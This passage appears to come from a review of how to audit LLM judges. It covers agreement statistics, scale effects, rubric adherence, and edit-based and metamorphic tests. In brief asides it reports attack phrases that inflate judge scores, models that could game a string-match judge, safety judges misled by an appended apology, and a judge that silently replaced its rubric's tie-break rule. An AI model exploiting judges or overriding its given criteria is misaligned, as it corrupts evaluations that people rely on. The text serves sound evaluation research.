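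Most rating tasks force people to pick one answer even when they find more than one reasonable, and this loses information. If 100 people rate a comment, 40 might choose "toxic" and 60 "not toxic". Those ratings could come from 40 people who consider it clearly toxic and 60 who consider it clearly not toxic. They could also come from 20 people who consider it clearly not toxic and 80 who find both answers reasonable and split evenly when forced to choose. The gold label is "not toxic" in both cases, but 40% of people would accept "toxic" as a fair description in the first case and 80% would in the second. A platform that removes anything most people could reasonably call toxic should therefore keep the comment in the first case and delete it in the second.

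Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show which case holds unless the instructions specify how to resolve such items. Agreement can therefore mislead in both directions. A judge may find exactly the same answers reasonable as humans do but still score badly because it chooses differently among them. It may also match the humans' forced choices while differing considerably from them on which answers are acceptable.

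To find out how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks, asking each model for a single answer and, separately, for every answer it considered reasonable. The models resolved unclear cases very differently. When rating the fluency of summaries, a model that had picked the negative answer had an estimated 0.1 to 0.53 chance of also accepting the positive one, depending on the model.

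Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing judges by their agreement with forced-choice human ratings, in which raters had to pick a single answer, selected judges that performed up to 30% worse on their intended task. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight on forced-choice agreement, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh. The human decisions in this comparison are partly simulated, because the datasets contained only forced choices and the researchers had to assume a range of values for how often people would have accepted a second answer. The result therefore shows how wrong a ranking of judges can be, but does not measure the error in published rankings.

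The best remedy is to fix the instructions, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Failing that, raters can mark every answer they would accept. About 100 items rated both this way and by forced choice were enough to correct most of the error in a larger forced-choice dataset.

The problem affects argument quality, where a careful rater could often defend either a 1 or a 2 for sufficiency. The "cannot judge" option in the Dagstuhl corpus doesn't help such a rater. Restricting the comparison to unanimous ratings, as Mirzakhmedova and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem either, since three experts can all hesitate between 1 and 2 and all settle on 2.

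### How the rating scale changes agreement

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. Raters could give fractional scores, so the scales differed only in their range. If people and models had only converted the same judgment to each scale, agreement would have stayed the same.

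Agreement changed somewhat with the scoring scale. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 gives the best alignment. That scale is a reasonable default, but 0–10 did best on MT-Bench (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5), and 0–100 did best on a test of sentence similarity. With only 25 items per benchmark, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

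The models also scored inconsistently across scales. Li and colleagues converted all the scores to a common range and measured how well each model's scores on the three scales agreed. Agreement averaged 0.95 for detecting toxicity but 0.74 for rating chatbot answers on MT-Bench, where one small model's agreement was only 0.48. Studies that use different scales may therefore not be comparable, particularly on subjective tasks.

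Agreement depended far more on the choice of items than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was about 0.9 for sentence similarity and for moral choices, but below 0.6 on three of the six benchmarks, including SummEval. The pooled figure of 0.853 doesn't show this variation. The intraclass correlation rises when items differ widely, as they do when six unrelated tasks are mixed, and any competent rater will reproduce those differences. A pooled figure may therefore reflect the easy distinctions between tasks more than the fine distinctions within one.

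### Why agreement doesn't reveal the process

Better statistics and cleaner labels would solve many of these problems, but a deeper one would remain. The argument goes as follows:

1. An agreement statistic depends only on two lists of scores, the judge's and the humans'.
2. For any finite set of items, several different ways of judging can produce the same list of scores. A judge could apply the criteria, or it could reward length, confident wording or familiar opinions that happen to go with quality in that set.
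3. These ways of judging give different scores on other items.
4. Therefore agreement alone can't show which of them the judge used, or how it will score items on which they differ.

Two LLM judges can look interchangeable when compared only on agreement with human labels, yet differ in how strongly they favor one answer position. Norman and colleagues found this on MT-Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human labels 82.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 82.5%, and their kappas differed by just 0.01. But when the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, Flash's verdicts departed from an even split between the two positions by 12.5 percentage points, and Pro's by 0.2.

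The third premise can be challenged because the items on which two ways of judging differ may be rare or may never come up. High agreement is also evidence about the judging process, since it rules out every process that would have produced very different scores, and it rules out more when the test items are more varied. The argument shows only that agreement alone can never fully identify the process.

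Chehbouni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from measurement theory. They argue that researchers adopted LLM judges without properly testing four assumptions: that the judges can stand in for humans, are capable evaluators, work at scale and save money. Their framework divides validity into seven components, and agreement with humans provides evidence for only one, convergent validity. Agreement doesn't show that the scores cover every relevant aspect of quality, that they measure nothing else, or that they predict anything useful. Their position paper, based on a selective reading of well-known work, makes a good case that evidence of validity is missing, but it doesn't show that the judges are invalid.

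### Is matching the scores enough?

If the test items are a random sample of the items the judge will score later, agreement on the sample is a fair estimate of agreement on the rest, however the judge reaches its scores. Up to a point, this supports the argument that a developer who wants to know which of nine models is best only needs a judge that ranks them correctly, no matter how it does so.

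A judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient can still rank models in the right order. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, a task so clear that human markers agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. One judge was a plain text search that marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer. Its agreement with humans on individual answers was mediocre, at 0.64 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa. But its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, as good as that of GPT-4 Turbo, which agreed with humans much better on individual answers.

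The nine models differed widely in ability, from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, so ranking them correctly was probably not very hard. Telling two strong models apart would be a harder test.

The same result is also a very good illustration of the second premise. A text search doesn't take account of what an answer means, yet it reproduces the human ranking almost perfectly. It works because the correct answer tends to appear in a model's response when the model has learned it and to be absent otherwise.

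That regularity would disappear if a model were trained to score well on the text search, because it could answer every question with a list of twenty plausible names and get full marks. The developer's reply therefore holds only if nobody optimises against the judge. Using judges to supply rewards in training violates this condition directly, and public leaderboards violate it indirectly because companies compete to do well on them. Chehbouni and colleagues cite several known weaknesses that a developer could exploit, deliberately or not. Researchers have found short attack phrases that raise the scores that many different judges give. Judges also tend to overrate answers from their own model family, especially when the model under test was trained on data generated by a model closely related to the judge.

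The reply also depends on later items resembling the test items. Llama 3.3 70B's fall from fifth to 20th place shows what can happen when they don't. Chehbouni and colleagues describe another example, in which safety judges label unsafe text harmless after someone adds an apology to it. Few of the texts used to validate such a judge were probably both unsafe and polite, so agreement on those texts gave little warning of this error.

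Even when both conditions hold, the reply applies mostly to rankings. In the trivia experiment, some judges with over 90% agreement still gave models total scores more than 10 points away from the human ones, which matters if a score has to clear a fixed threshold. An accurate class ranking also doesn't help a student whose own mark is wrong. People who use the rationale to improve an essay or contest a decision need more than a matching score, since a judge can reach the right verdict for reasons no human gave or because of a cue the rationale omits.

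### Judges that agree with each other

When human ratings are scarce, developers often check whether several LLM judges agree with one another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges that agree with one another also agree with people. The study covers 42 judges, but its most informative part compares five judges' scores for 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages with those of three human raters per answer. The table shows the average correlation between two judges, between two humans, and between a judge and a human.

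| Criterion | Judge–judge | Human–human | Judge–human | Judge–human as share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

Mukherjee and colleagues class the first two criteria as subjective and task quality as verifiable. All raters are noisy, but if judges and humans were measuring the same thing, a judge and a human should agree about as well as two judges or two humans do. On linguistic acceptability, the judge-human correlation would then be about 0.36, but it is 0.21. The judges' scores have something in common that the humans' scores lack or have to a lesser degree.

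The "geometry" in the title comes from treating each rater's scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension per item. After centring the scores on their mean, the angle between two arrows depends only on their correlation:

$$\theta = \arccos |r|$$

An angle of 0° means perfect agreement, and 90° means no relation. Mukherjee and colleagues compared each judge and a third human rater with the average of two other human raters. The judges' angles were 9° to 11° larger than the third human's on the two subjective criteria, but only 4° larger on task quality.

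Judge-human and human-human agreement must be measured against the same target, because an average of several people is less noisy than one person and therefore easier to agree with. On task quality, the judges' correlation with humans rose from 0.418 to 0.519 when they were compared with the average of all three humans, which is higher than the 0.474 between individual humans. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would wrongly suggest that the judges agree with people better than people agree with each other. Claims that a judge has reached "human-level agreement" should be checked for this mismatch.

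Adding more judges helps only partly. On task quality, the average of two judges was closer to the human reference than the third human was. On the subjective criteria, all five judges together were not as close as the third human, and Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would not be. That calculation extrapolates from five points, and the predicted shortfall for hallucinations is less than one degree, so it is too early to say that a panel could never match the third human. However, the comparison unfairly favors the panel, because averaging removes its noise but not the single human's.

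The study's other benchmark, on health advice, gave much worse results. When 14 judges chose the better of two answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with humans. But that dataset merges its human raters into one set of labels, so agreement among the humans can't be measured, and the low kappa with humans could partly reflect unreliable labels. The contrast between subjective and verifiable criteria also rests on a single verifiable criterion. The gap varied greatly by language and almost vanished in Telugu.

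### Do judges and humans struggle with the same items?

A judge can agree with humans fairly well overall and still make mistakes where humans would not. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in SummEval's 1,600 summaries. They compared eight human raters with 17 small open-weight judges on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance.

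They used a many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and separates the quality of a text from the strictness of its raters. For a rating of summary *i* by rater *r* on dimension *d*, the odds of a score of *c* + 1 rather than *c* depend on four things:

$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the strictness of the rater, δ how hard it is to score well on the dimension, and τ how hard it is to move up from a given point on the scale. The fitted model predicts every rating. For each summary and dimension, Cong and colleagues averaged the distances between the actual and predicted ratings, and called the result the residual hardness. If the model predicts 4.2 from each of three raters and they give 5, 5 and 2, the residual hardness is about 1.3.

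The judges' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37 with the humans' estimates. For residual hardness, which concerns how difficult the items are, the correlation was only 0.15. When Cong and colleagues kept only the expert raters and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but for hardness it was only 0.09.

Some of this may be noise, because each item's hardness depends on only a few ratings, just three in the expert comparison, and two noisy measures can correlate weakly even when the patterns behind them match. The differences between dimensions are less likely to be noise, because each is averaged across 1,600 summaries. Cong and colleagues called an item hard for a group if its hardness was above that group's median. On consistency, 75% of items were hard for the judges and 51% for the humans. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. This may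 be because small models struggle to check a summary against its source, while people have different ideas of what makes a text coherent.

Summaries labelled "hard" may not actually be difficult to judge, because the model assigns each summary one overall quality for all four dimensions. A summary that is accurate but badly organised will therefore have large residuals even if every rater agrees about it. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that residual hardness can reflect poor model fit as well as real difficulty. Their largest judge has 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

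If the pattern holds up, it would help people decide where to use their limited time for human review. Cong and colleagues tried to predict which items would be easy for humans and hard for the judges, using simple features such as length and number of digits. Their predictions scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is too weak to select individual items for human review. For now, a more practical rule would be to have people recheck a larger share of a small judge's consistency scores than of its fluency scores.

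## Whether the judge applies the criteria it was given

An auditor can check instructional alignment directly by comparing the judge's rationale with its prompt. The auditor can also change the instructions and see whether the scores change accordingly, or edit the judged text so that only one quality changes and see which scores move. Those two tests need only scores, so they work even on a judge that outputs only a number. They can also reveal when a judge's scores depend on a different criterion from the one its rationale discusses.

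### Reading the rationale

A careful reading has five steps:

1. Copy the criterion's name, definition and score descriptions from the prompt.
2. Break the rationale into separate claims about the text, and note which criterion each claim belongs to.
3. Check that at least one claim is about the criterion the judge had to score.
4. Check that this claim uses the definition in the prompt and not another sense of the same word.
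5. Check that no claim about a different criterion counts towards the score.

Suppose a judge scoring the bus argument for sufficiency writes that one neighbour is too little evidence and that the argument is clumsily worded. The remark about evidence passes steps 3 and 4, but wording is a matter of clarity, so the rationale fails step 5 even though the low score is right.

Recent models still make mistakes that this kind of reading would catch. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from judges that checked the work of AI agents. One criterion required the agent to merge similar software tests. GPT-5.4 passed the work because the agent had merged some of them, although other repetitive tests remained. Another criterion required all text shown to users to be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced this with a general rule about matching the user's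 language, and passed English text because the user had written in English. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake and failed an answer for not calling a search filter "necessary", which the rubric didn't require. These cases were chosen to illustrate types of error, so they don't show how common the errors are.

The check also depends on how finely the rubric divides quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. An auditor can compare a rationale with an atomic criterion almost word by word. If the criterion is "overall quality", nearly any remark is relevant, so almost any rationale passes the check.

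Even a perfect rationale shows only that the judge can write about the criterion. To find out whether the criterion affects the score, the auditor has to change the judge's input and see whether the score changes.

### Removing detail from the instructions

If a judge's scores depend on its criteria, taking the criteria away should make the scores worse. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested this with four levels of instruction:

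1. No prompt. The researchers measured only how predictable the model found the text.
2. A generic prompt to rate the quality of the response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good).
3. The same scale plus the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", without a definition.
4. The full rubric, with a definition and a description of each score. For logicality, a 1 meant a story "full of absurd things".

The measure of predictability is called perplexity. For a response with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, written for a task *a*, it is

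$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid a, x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Text that resembles a model's training data has low perplexity. Perplexity is a useful baseline because it measures only how familiar the text is to the model, regardless of the criterion.

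Murugadoss and colleagues tested the judges on eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria, including the fluency of news summaries, the surprise in short stories and the logic of maths solutions. Each judge rated every response 20 times, and the researchers correlated the average rating with the human rating.

| Judge | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion's name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
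| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Across these six judges, naming the criterion raised the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.34, and the full rubric raised it only to 0.36. GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing from the definitions and score descriptions, and Phi-3 did worse with them. Prometheus-2, which was fine-tuned for evaluation, had a correlation of 0.266 when given the full rubric and 0.333 using perplexity alone.

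Full rubrics helped more where the criteria were unusual or the task was hard. On one collection of stories, the average correlation rose from 0.273 with the criterion's name to 0.340 with the full rubric. On step-by-step reasoning problems, it rose from 0.349 to 0.392.

Murugadoss and colleagues also report that perplexity beat prompting on criteria about the text itself, by 0.51 to 0.44. That advantage depends largely on two criteria, harmlessness and readability. Perplexity correlates perfectly (1.000) with human ratings of harmlessness, which almost never happens with real ratings unless there are very few of them. On readability, it scores 0.731, against 0.341 for the full rubric. On the other five text criteria the paper reports individually, perplexity averages 0.42 and the full rubric 0.43.

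A judge could do fairly well on common benchmarks without using its rubric. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that models given only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

This experiment can't show whether the judges ignored their rubrics. Detailed instructions may add nothing because the judge disregards them or because it would apply the same criteria without them, much as an experienced teacher gains little from a definition of "coherent". Correlation with human ratings is also an indirect measure, because a rubric could change many individual scores without changing the correlation.

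### More detail for newer judges

Later results on detailed instructions are mixed. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave judges an essay rubric with three example essays and extra context, and used a separate call for each criterion. On one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters rose on all five criteria, by 0.05 to 0.11 on Kendall's τ. Llama 3.1 70B's agreement rose on none and fell on some. The study tested these changes together, so the gain may have come from the examples and not from a better description of the criteria.

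In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five more recent judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They identified the clauses of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them more clearly, without seeing any human ratings. On SummEval, the set of human-rated summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had hardly any effect, so the judges were responding to what the contested clauses said.

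Their agreement with human experts didn't improve, however (change −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly changed. A plausible explanation is that the rewriting resolved each ambiguity the way Claude Opus 5.5 understood it, and the human experts had never seen the rewritten rubrics. Current judges do use their rubrics, but a clearer rubric can lead them to agree on an interpretation that differs from the human experts'.

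### Instructions that conflict with the judge's habits

Giving a judge instructions that differ from the standards it would use by default can show whether it follows them or merely happens to agree with them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, in which 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labelled users' requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Removing the policy changed accuracy by only about 0.02, much as in the earlier experiment.

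The researchers then changed the policy. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. A stricter version made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm. For each new policy *s′*, they measured how many verdicts changed from those under the original policy *s*:

$$\text{Steer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[f(x_i \mid s') \neq f(x_i \mid s)\right]$$

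On a multilingual dataset, the new policies required changes to more than 15% of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5%.

The judges could understand the policies well enough. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts under the same definitions. Most judges also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Claude models were among the exceptions, misjudging 15% to 45% of the dangerous requests that had nothing to do with sport. The word "safe" apparently makes a judge fall back on the definition it learned in training.

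Developers may want a safety model to resist new definitions of "safe", since users could easily abuse one that accepts any definition. Judges may be more flexible about criteria such as clarity or relevance. But a company with its own safety policy can't assume that a judge will apply the policy just because it is in the prompt.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher version of the test, reversing the meaning of medical criteria and leaving the answers unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. When the researchers instead kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it, the verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

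These figures overstate the problem. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria. More importantly, reversing a criterion shouldn't always reverse the verdict. If the criterion is "advises the patient to see a doctor today" and its reverse is "advises the patient not to see a doctor today", an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both. An auditor using this test should first have people mark the pairs where the verdict should change.

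### Instructions that change only in form

Some changes to the instructions shouldn't affect the verdict. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scoring scale, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and kept every description the same. A judge that follows the descriptions should reach the same verdict on either scale. On a five-point scale, subtracting the reversed score from 6 should therefore give the original score.

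Judges also vary when nothing has changed, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal prompt twice. They then compared how often the two normal runs matched with how often the normal and reversed runs matched:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

When the prompt stayed the same, Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its scores on SummEval and GPT-5.4 repeated 86.2%. Reversing the scale left similar shares unchanged, 80.8% for Gemma and 81.9% for GPT-5.4, but this was a drop of 17 percentage points for Gemma and only four for GPT-5.4. Any test that changes the instructions needs this kind of baseline to separate the effect of the change from ordinary noise.

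Δ exceeded the 0.02 threshold in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini lost 25 points on SummEval. GPT-5.4 did much better on most benchmarks but still lost about 16 points on MT-Bench, which used a 1-to-10 scale. Kim and colleagues count only exact matches, so a slip from 4 to 3 counts as much as a complete reversal. They also didn't test people, who would probably make some mistakes on a scale where 1 is the best score.

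*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift depending on which others it assesses at the same time, even though the response stays the same. Auditors can easily test for this without new texts by scoring a criterion alone and then again alongside others.

### Editing the text so that one criterion changes

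An auditor can also keep the instructions fixed and change the text. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a criterion and an edit that should damage only that quality, such as adding spelling mistakes to test grammaticality.
2. Have people confirm that the edit lowers the target criterion and leaves the others alone.
3. Have the judge score the original and edited texts on every criterion.
4. Average the drop on each criterion over many texts.

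For an edit *p* and a criterion *c*, the average drop is

$$d_{p,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[M(x_k, c) - M(p(x_k), c)\right]$$

where *M* is the judge's score. The drop should be large on the target criterion, which makes this a directional test, and close to zero on unrelated ones, which makes it an invariance test.

The best-known early version of this test is in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had noticed that GPT-3.5 gave much more similar scores across criteria than people did, and that its explanations of fluency scores also discussed other qualities. They took 1,000 texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, and had GPT-4 make 18 kinds of edit to each. Forty people then judged which criteria the edits affected in a sample. When they had detailed definitions, 94.4% of their judgments matched what the researchers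 expected.

The table shows some of GPT-3.5's average drops on a five-point scale.

| Edit | Target criterion | Drop | Unrelated criterion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | Coherence | 1.16 |
| Contradict a fact in the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | Grammaticality | 2.78 |
| Swap the order of sentences | Coherence | 0.15 | Grammaticality | 0.17 |
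| Delete a sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | Coherence | 0.09 |

GPT-3.5 lowered scores for errors unrelated to the criterion and barely lowered them for relevant ones. It took almost three points off a summary's grammar score for a false statement in grammatical English, but almost nothing off the coherence score when the sentences were in the wrong order. GPT-4 was better at noticing relevant changes but even worse at ignoring unrelated ones. An early version of Prometheus did worst on both.

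Hu and colleagues tried five definitions of different lengths, from a bare name to a full list of score descriptions. GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same with all of them, while human raters did respond to the differences. The model still overreacted to grammar mistakes and contradictions when the prompt contained no criterion. The researchers also told the model to use only the given criterion, had it list the relevant problems before scoring, had it check its own evaluation, and gave it the definitions of the other criteria for contrast, but none of these fixes worked consistently.

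All these models are now obsolete, and the size of their errors is weak evidence about current ones. But the general problem has persisted. In Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark, judges gave near-identical scores on different criteria. The seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* also reacted too weakly to changes in the quality they were judging. They tended to notice edits that made a claim cover more cases, but largely missed edits that made a claim more definite. A test with only one kind of edit could miss this difference.

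An invariance test should also include human scores, since people too let one strong impression affect their scores on other criteria, which psychologists call the halo effect. To limit this effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time by default. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares the effect in essay scores from LLMs and trained raters. Without such a comparison, an auditor could fail an LLM judge for a fault that a human replacement would share.

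### Tests written for a particular judge

The edits in Hu and colleagues' test took a lot of planning, and they don't transfer well to other criteria. For example, adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its concision score but may raise its coverage score. A standard test that assumes lengthening a text should never change its score would be wrong for both criteria.

*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes a system that automatically designs the edits for each judge. It uses metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for testing programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester needs to know only how a particular edit should change the score, not what score the text deserves.

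An AI agent reads the judge's instructions, its code and some sample texts. It works from six general requirements. For example, the judge's scores should move in the right direction when a quality increases and stay stable when nothing relevant changes. From these requirements, the agent identifies abilities that this particular judge needs, writes "recipes" for testing them, and produces test cases from each recipe.

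For a toxicity judge, the agent decided that the judge should recognise insults without swear words. It took a neutral report about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a remark that the local residents' association was at the level of a daycare room and needed its documents in large print with pictures. The toxicity score of the longer text should then be no lower than the original score, apart from a small tolerance for noise:

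$$s_{\text{edited}} \geq s_{\text{original}} - \varepsilon$$

A generated test can itself be wrong, so three runs of GPT-5.2 vote on three questions. Does the recipe fit the judge's purpose? Does the new text actually contain the intended edit? Does the expected change in score apply to this pair of texts? The estimated probability that a test passes all three is

$$0.812 \times 0.708 \times 0.987 \approx 0.57$$

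The most common failure was a text that didn't carry out its recipe. A recipe counts as valid if at least six of its ten sampled cases pass.

SANE produced 133 recipes across five judges, which scored faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Of these recipes, 77 were valid, compared with 21 from the Judge Reliability Harness, an existing tool with a fixed set of tests. SANE's tests revealed at least one fault in all five judges, while the harness's tests did so in three.

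Ludwick and Hsiao also examined whether models that pass more of these tests agree more with people. They ranked 11 models by the share of 165 faithfulness tests each passed, and again by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a set of 777 examples with human labels. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.852, compared with 0.100 for the older tool.

SANE produced nearly the same ranking without human labels, which is encouraging. But the comparison covers only one criterion, and the older tool's pass rates are less precise because it had only 55 valid tests. No human checked whether GPT-5.2 had accepted the right tests.

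A judge can also pass that test by completely missing the insult about the daycare room, because it then gives both texts the same score. A stricter test would require the score to rise. SANE doesn't replace an invariance test across criteria either, since a judge with a high pass rate for toxicity could still change its fluency score when a text is rude.

### Literal and intended readings

All these tests rely on a shared understanding of what it means to apply a criterion. Often, a judge could reasonably follow either the criterion's wording or its purpose.

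Suppose a judge must fail any answer that makes a false claim about a certain drug. A patient asks about that drug, and the answer describes a different one. A judge that applies the criterion literally passes the answer, because it contains no false claim about the drug in the question. The judge may even write in its rationale that the answer is useless to the patient. Whoever wrote the criterion almost certainly wanted that answer to fail, but hadn't thought of the case.

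*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a clash of this kind, using interviews with maths teachers. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what a speaker meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them with the standard criteria of an Amazon evaluation service, and trained human raters scored a sample of 60.

In one excerpt, an interviewer says "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and the model interpreted this as astonishment. The human raters gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness, on the grounds that it added information the speaker hadn't stated. In another excerpt, a speaker says little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and the model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The human raters gave that interpretation 2.22, and the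 judge gave it 5.

Han and colleagues conclude that the judge penalised reasonable inferences and rewarded surface similarity. The first example fits this conclusion well, but the second is harder to explain as a literal reading, because a literal reader would have objected to "extensive". Both come from the cases with the largest disagreements, so they don't represent the judge's usual behaviour.

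The judge and the human raters also had different instructions. The raters scored how well an interpretation captured the speaker's intended meaning and kept its nuances. The judge scored faithfulness, defined as staying within the given context and avoiding unsupported information. Marking down an inference about someone's feelings is defensible under that definition, but the models had been told not to repeat the speaker's words. The researchers may therefore deserve much of the blame for choosing a ready-made criterion that didn't suit the task.

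A literal judge can report too few failures when the rubric lists faults, as in the drug example, because it overlooks faults the rubric didn't anticipate. It can also report too many when the rubric lists things an answer must contain, because it rejects good answers that use different words. A rubric with both kinds of criterion may lead to errors in both directions, so a literal judge's failure count is not always a lower bound on the true number.

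Auditors can look for this problem before they test the judge by writing a few borderline cases in which the literal and intended readings of the rubric lead to different verdicts. They can then ask the rubric's author which verdict is right and add the answers to the rubric. Any remaining disagreement is then easier to attribute to the judge.

### When following the rubric and matching people conflict

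Sometimes a rubric is poor, and a judge that departs from it agrees more closely with people. Whether that judge is failing depends on what one thinks the rubric is for.

On one view, a judge that silently replaces its rubric with "what people think" is failing, because the rubric specifies what the score should measure. *PReMISE* (2026) treats the same model with two different rubrics as two different evaluators, so a judge that replaces its rubric is no longer the evaluator its user chose. The user can't repair a faulty rubric if the judge hides the faults, and people whose work it scores can't know which standard to meet. The judge's idea of "what people think" may also be only what the model absorbed in training, which may not match what this user, profession or country thinks.

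*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example of silent replacement. Its judge compared two options on five yes-or-no criteria, under a rule that one option wins only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If one option passes three criteria and the other passes the remaining two, the rule gives no winner. In 577 such cases, the judge still picked a winner and made the same choice when the options swapped places. It always chose the option that met more criteria, a tie-break the instructions explicitly forbade. A person might well choose the same option, and an agreement score would then count the judge's choice as a success.

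The opposite answer is that a judge that departs from its rubric can still be doing its job, because a rubric is only a means of measuring quality. No author can anticipate every case, so people who use rubrics fill the gaps with common sense. They also ignore parts of the rubric. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the definition of fluency explicitly counted repetition as a fault, but the human raters overlooked it, as GPT-3.5 did. *PReMISE* describes a vague customer service rubric that could lead a judge to reward a fluent answer promising a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30. Few people would object if the judge went beyond that rubric and checked the policy.

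An audit of instructional alignment has to count a departure from the judge's criteria as a failure, because it tests whether the judge applied them. The judge may still be useful if its scores stand in for the opinions of human raters and the departure brings it closer to those opinions. The same departure is a serious fault when the judge enforces a policy.

The more generous answer also depends on the judge departing from the rubric because the rubric is poor. An auditor can test this with a sensible but unusual rubric, such as a safety policy for a country where alcohol is forbidden. A judge that falls back on its own standard here isn't responding to a flaw in the rubric. Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that, on safety at least, most judges apply their own standard by default. If so, when they improve on a bad rubric it is mostly by luck, and they will depart from a good one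 just as easily.

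## Whether the score follows from the stated reasons

A judge that applies the right criterion can still give a score that its rationale doesn't support. Chen, Yu and Flek report a good result on faithfulness alignment, but the value of such a result depends on how the auditor tests for consistency and how easily a judge can pass that test.

### The blind test

The most direct test hides the score and checks whether a reader can recover it from the reasons:

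1. Separate each of the judge's scores from its rationale.
2. Delete anything in the rationale that gives the score away.
3. Give a rationale grader (a person or another model) the criterion, the scoring scale and the rationale, but neither the score nor the text being judged.
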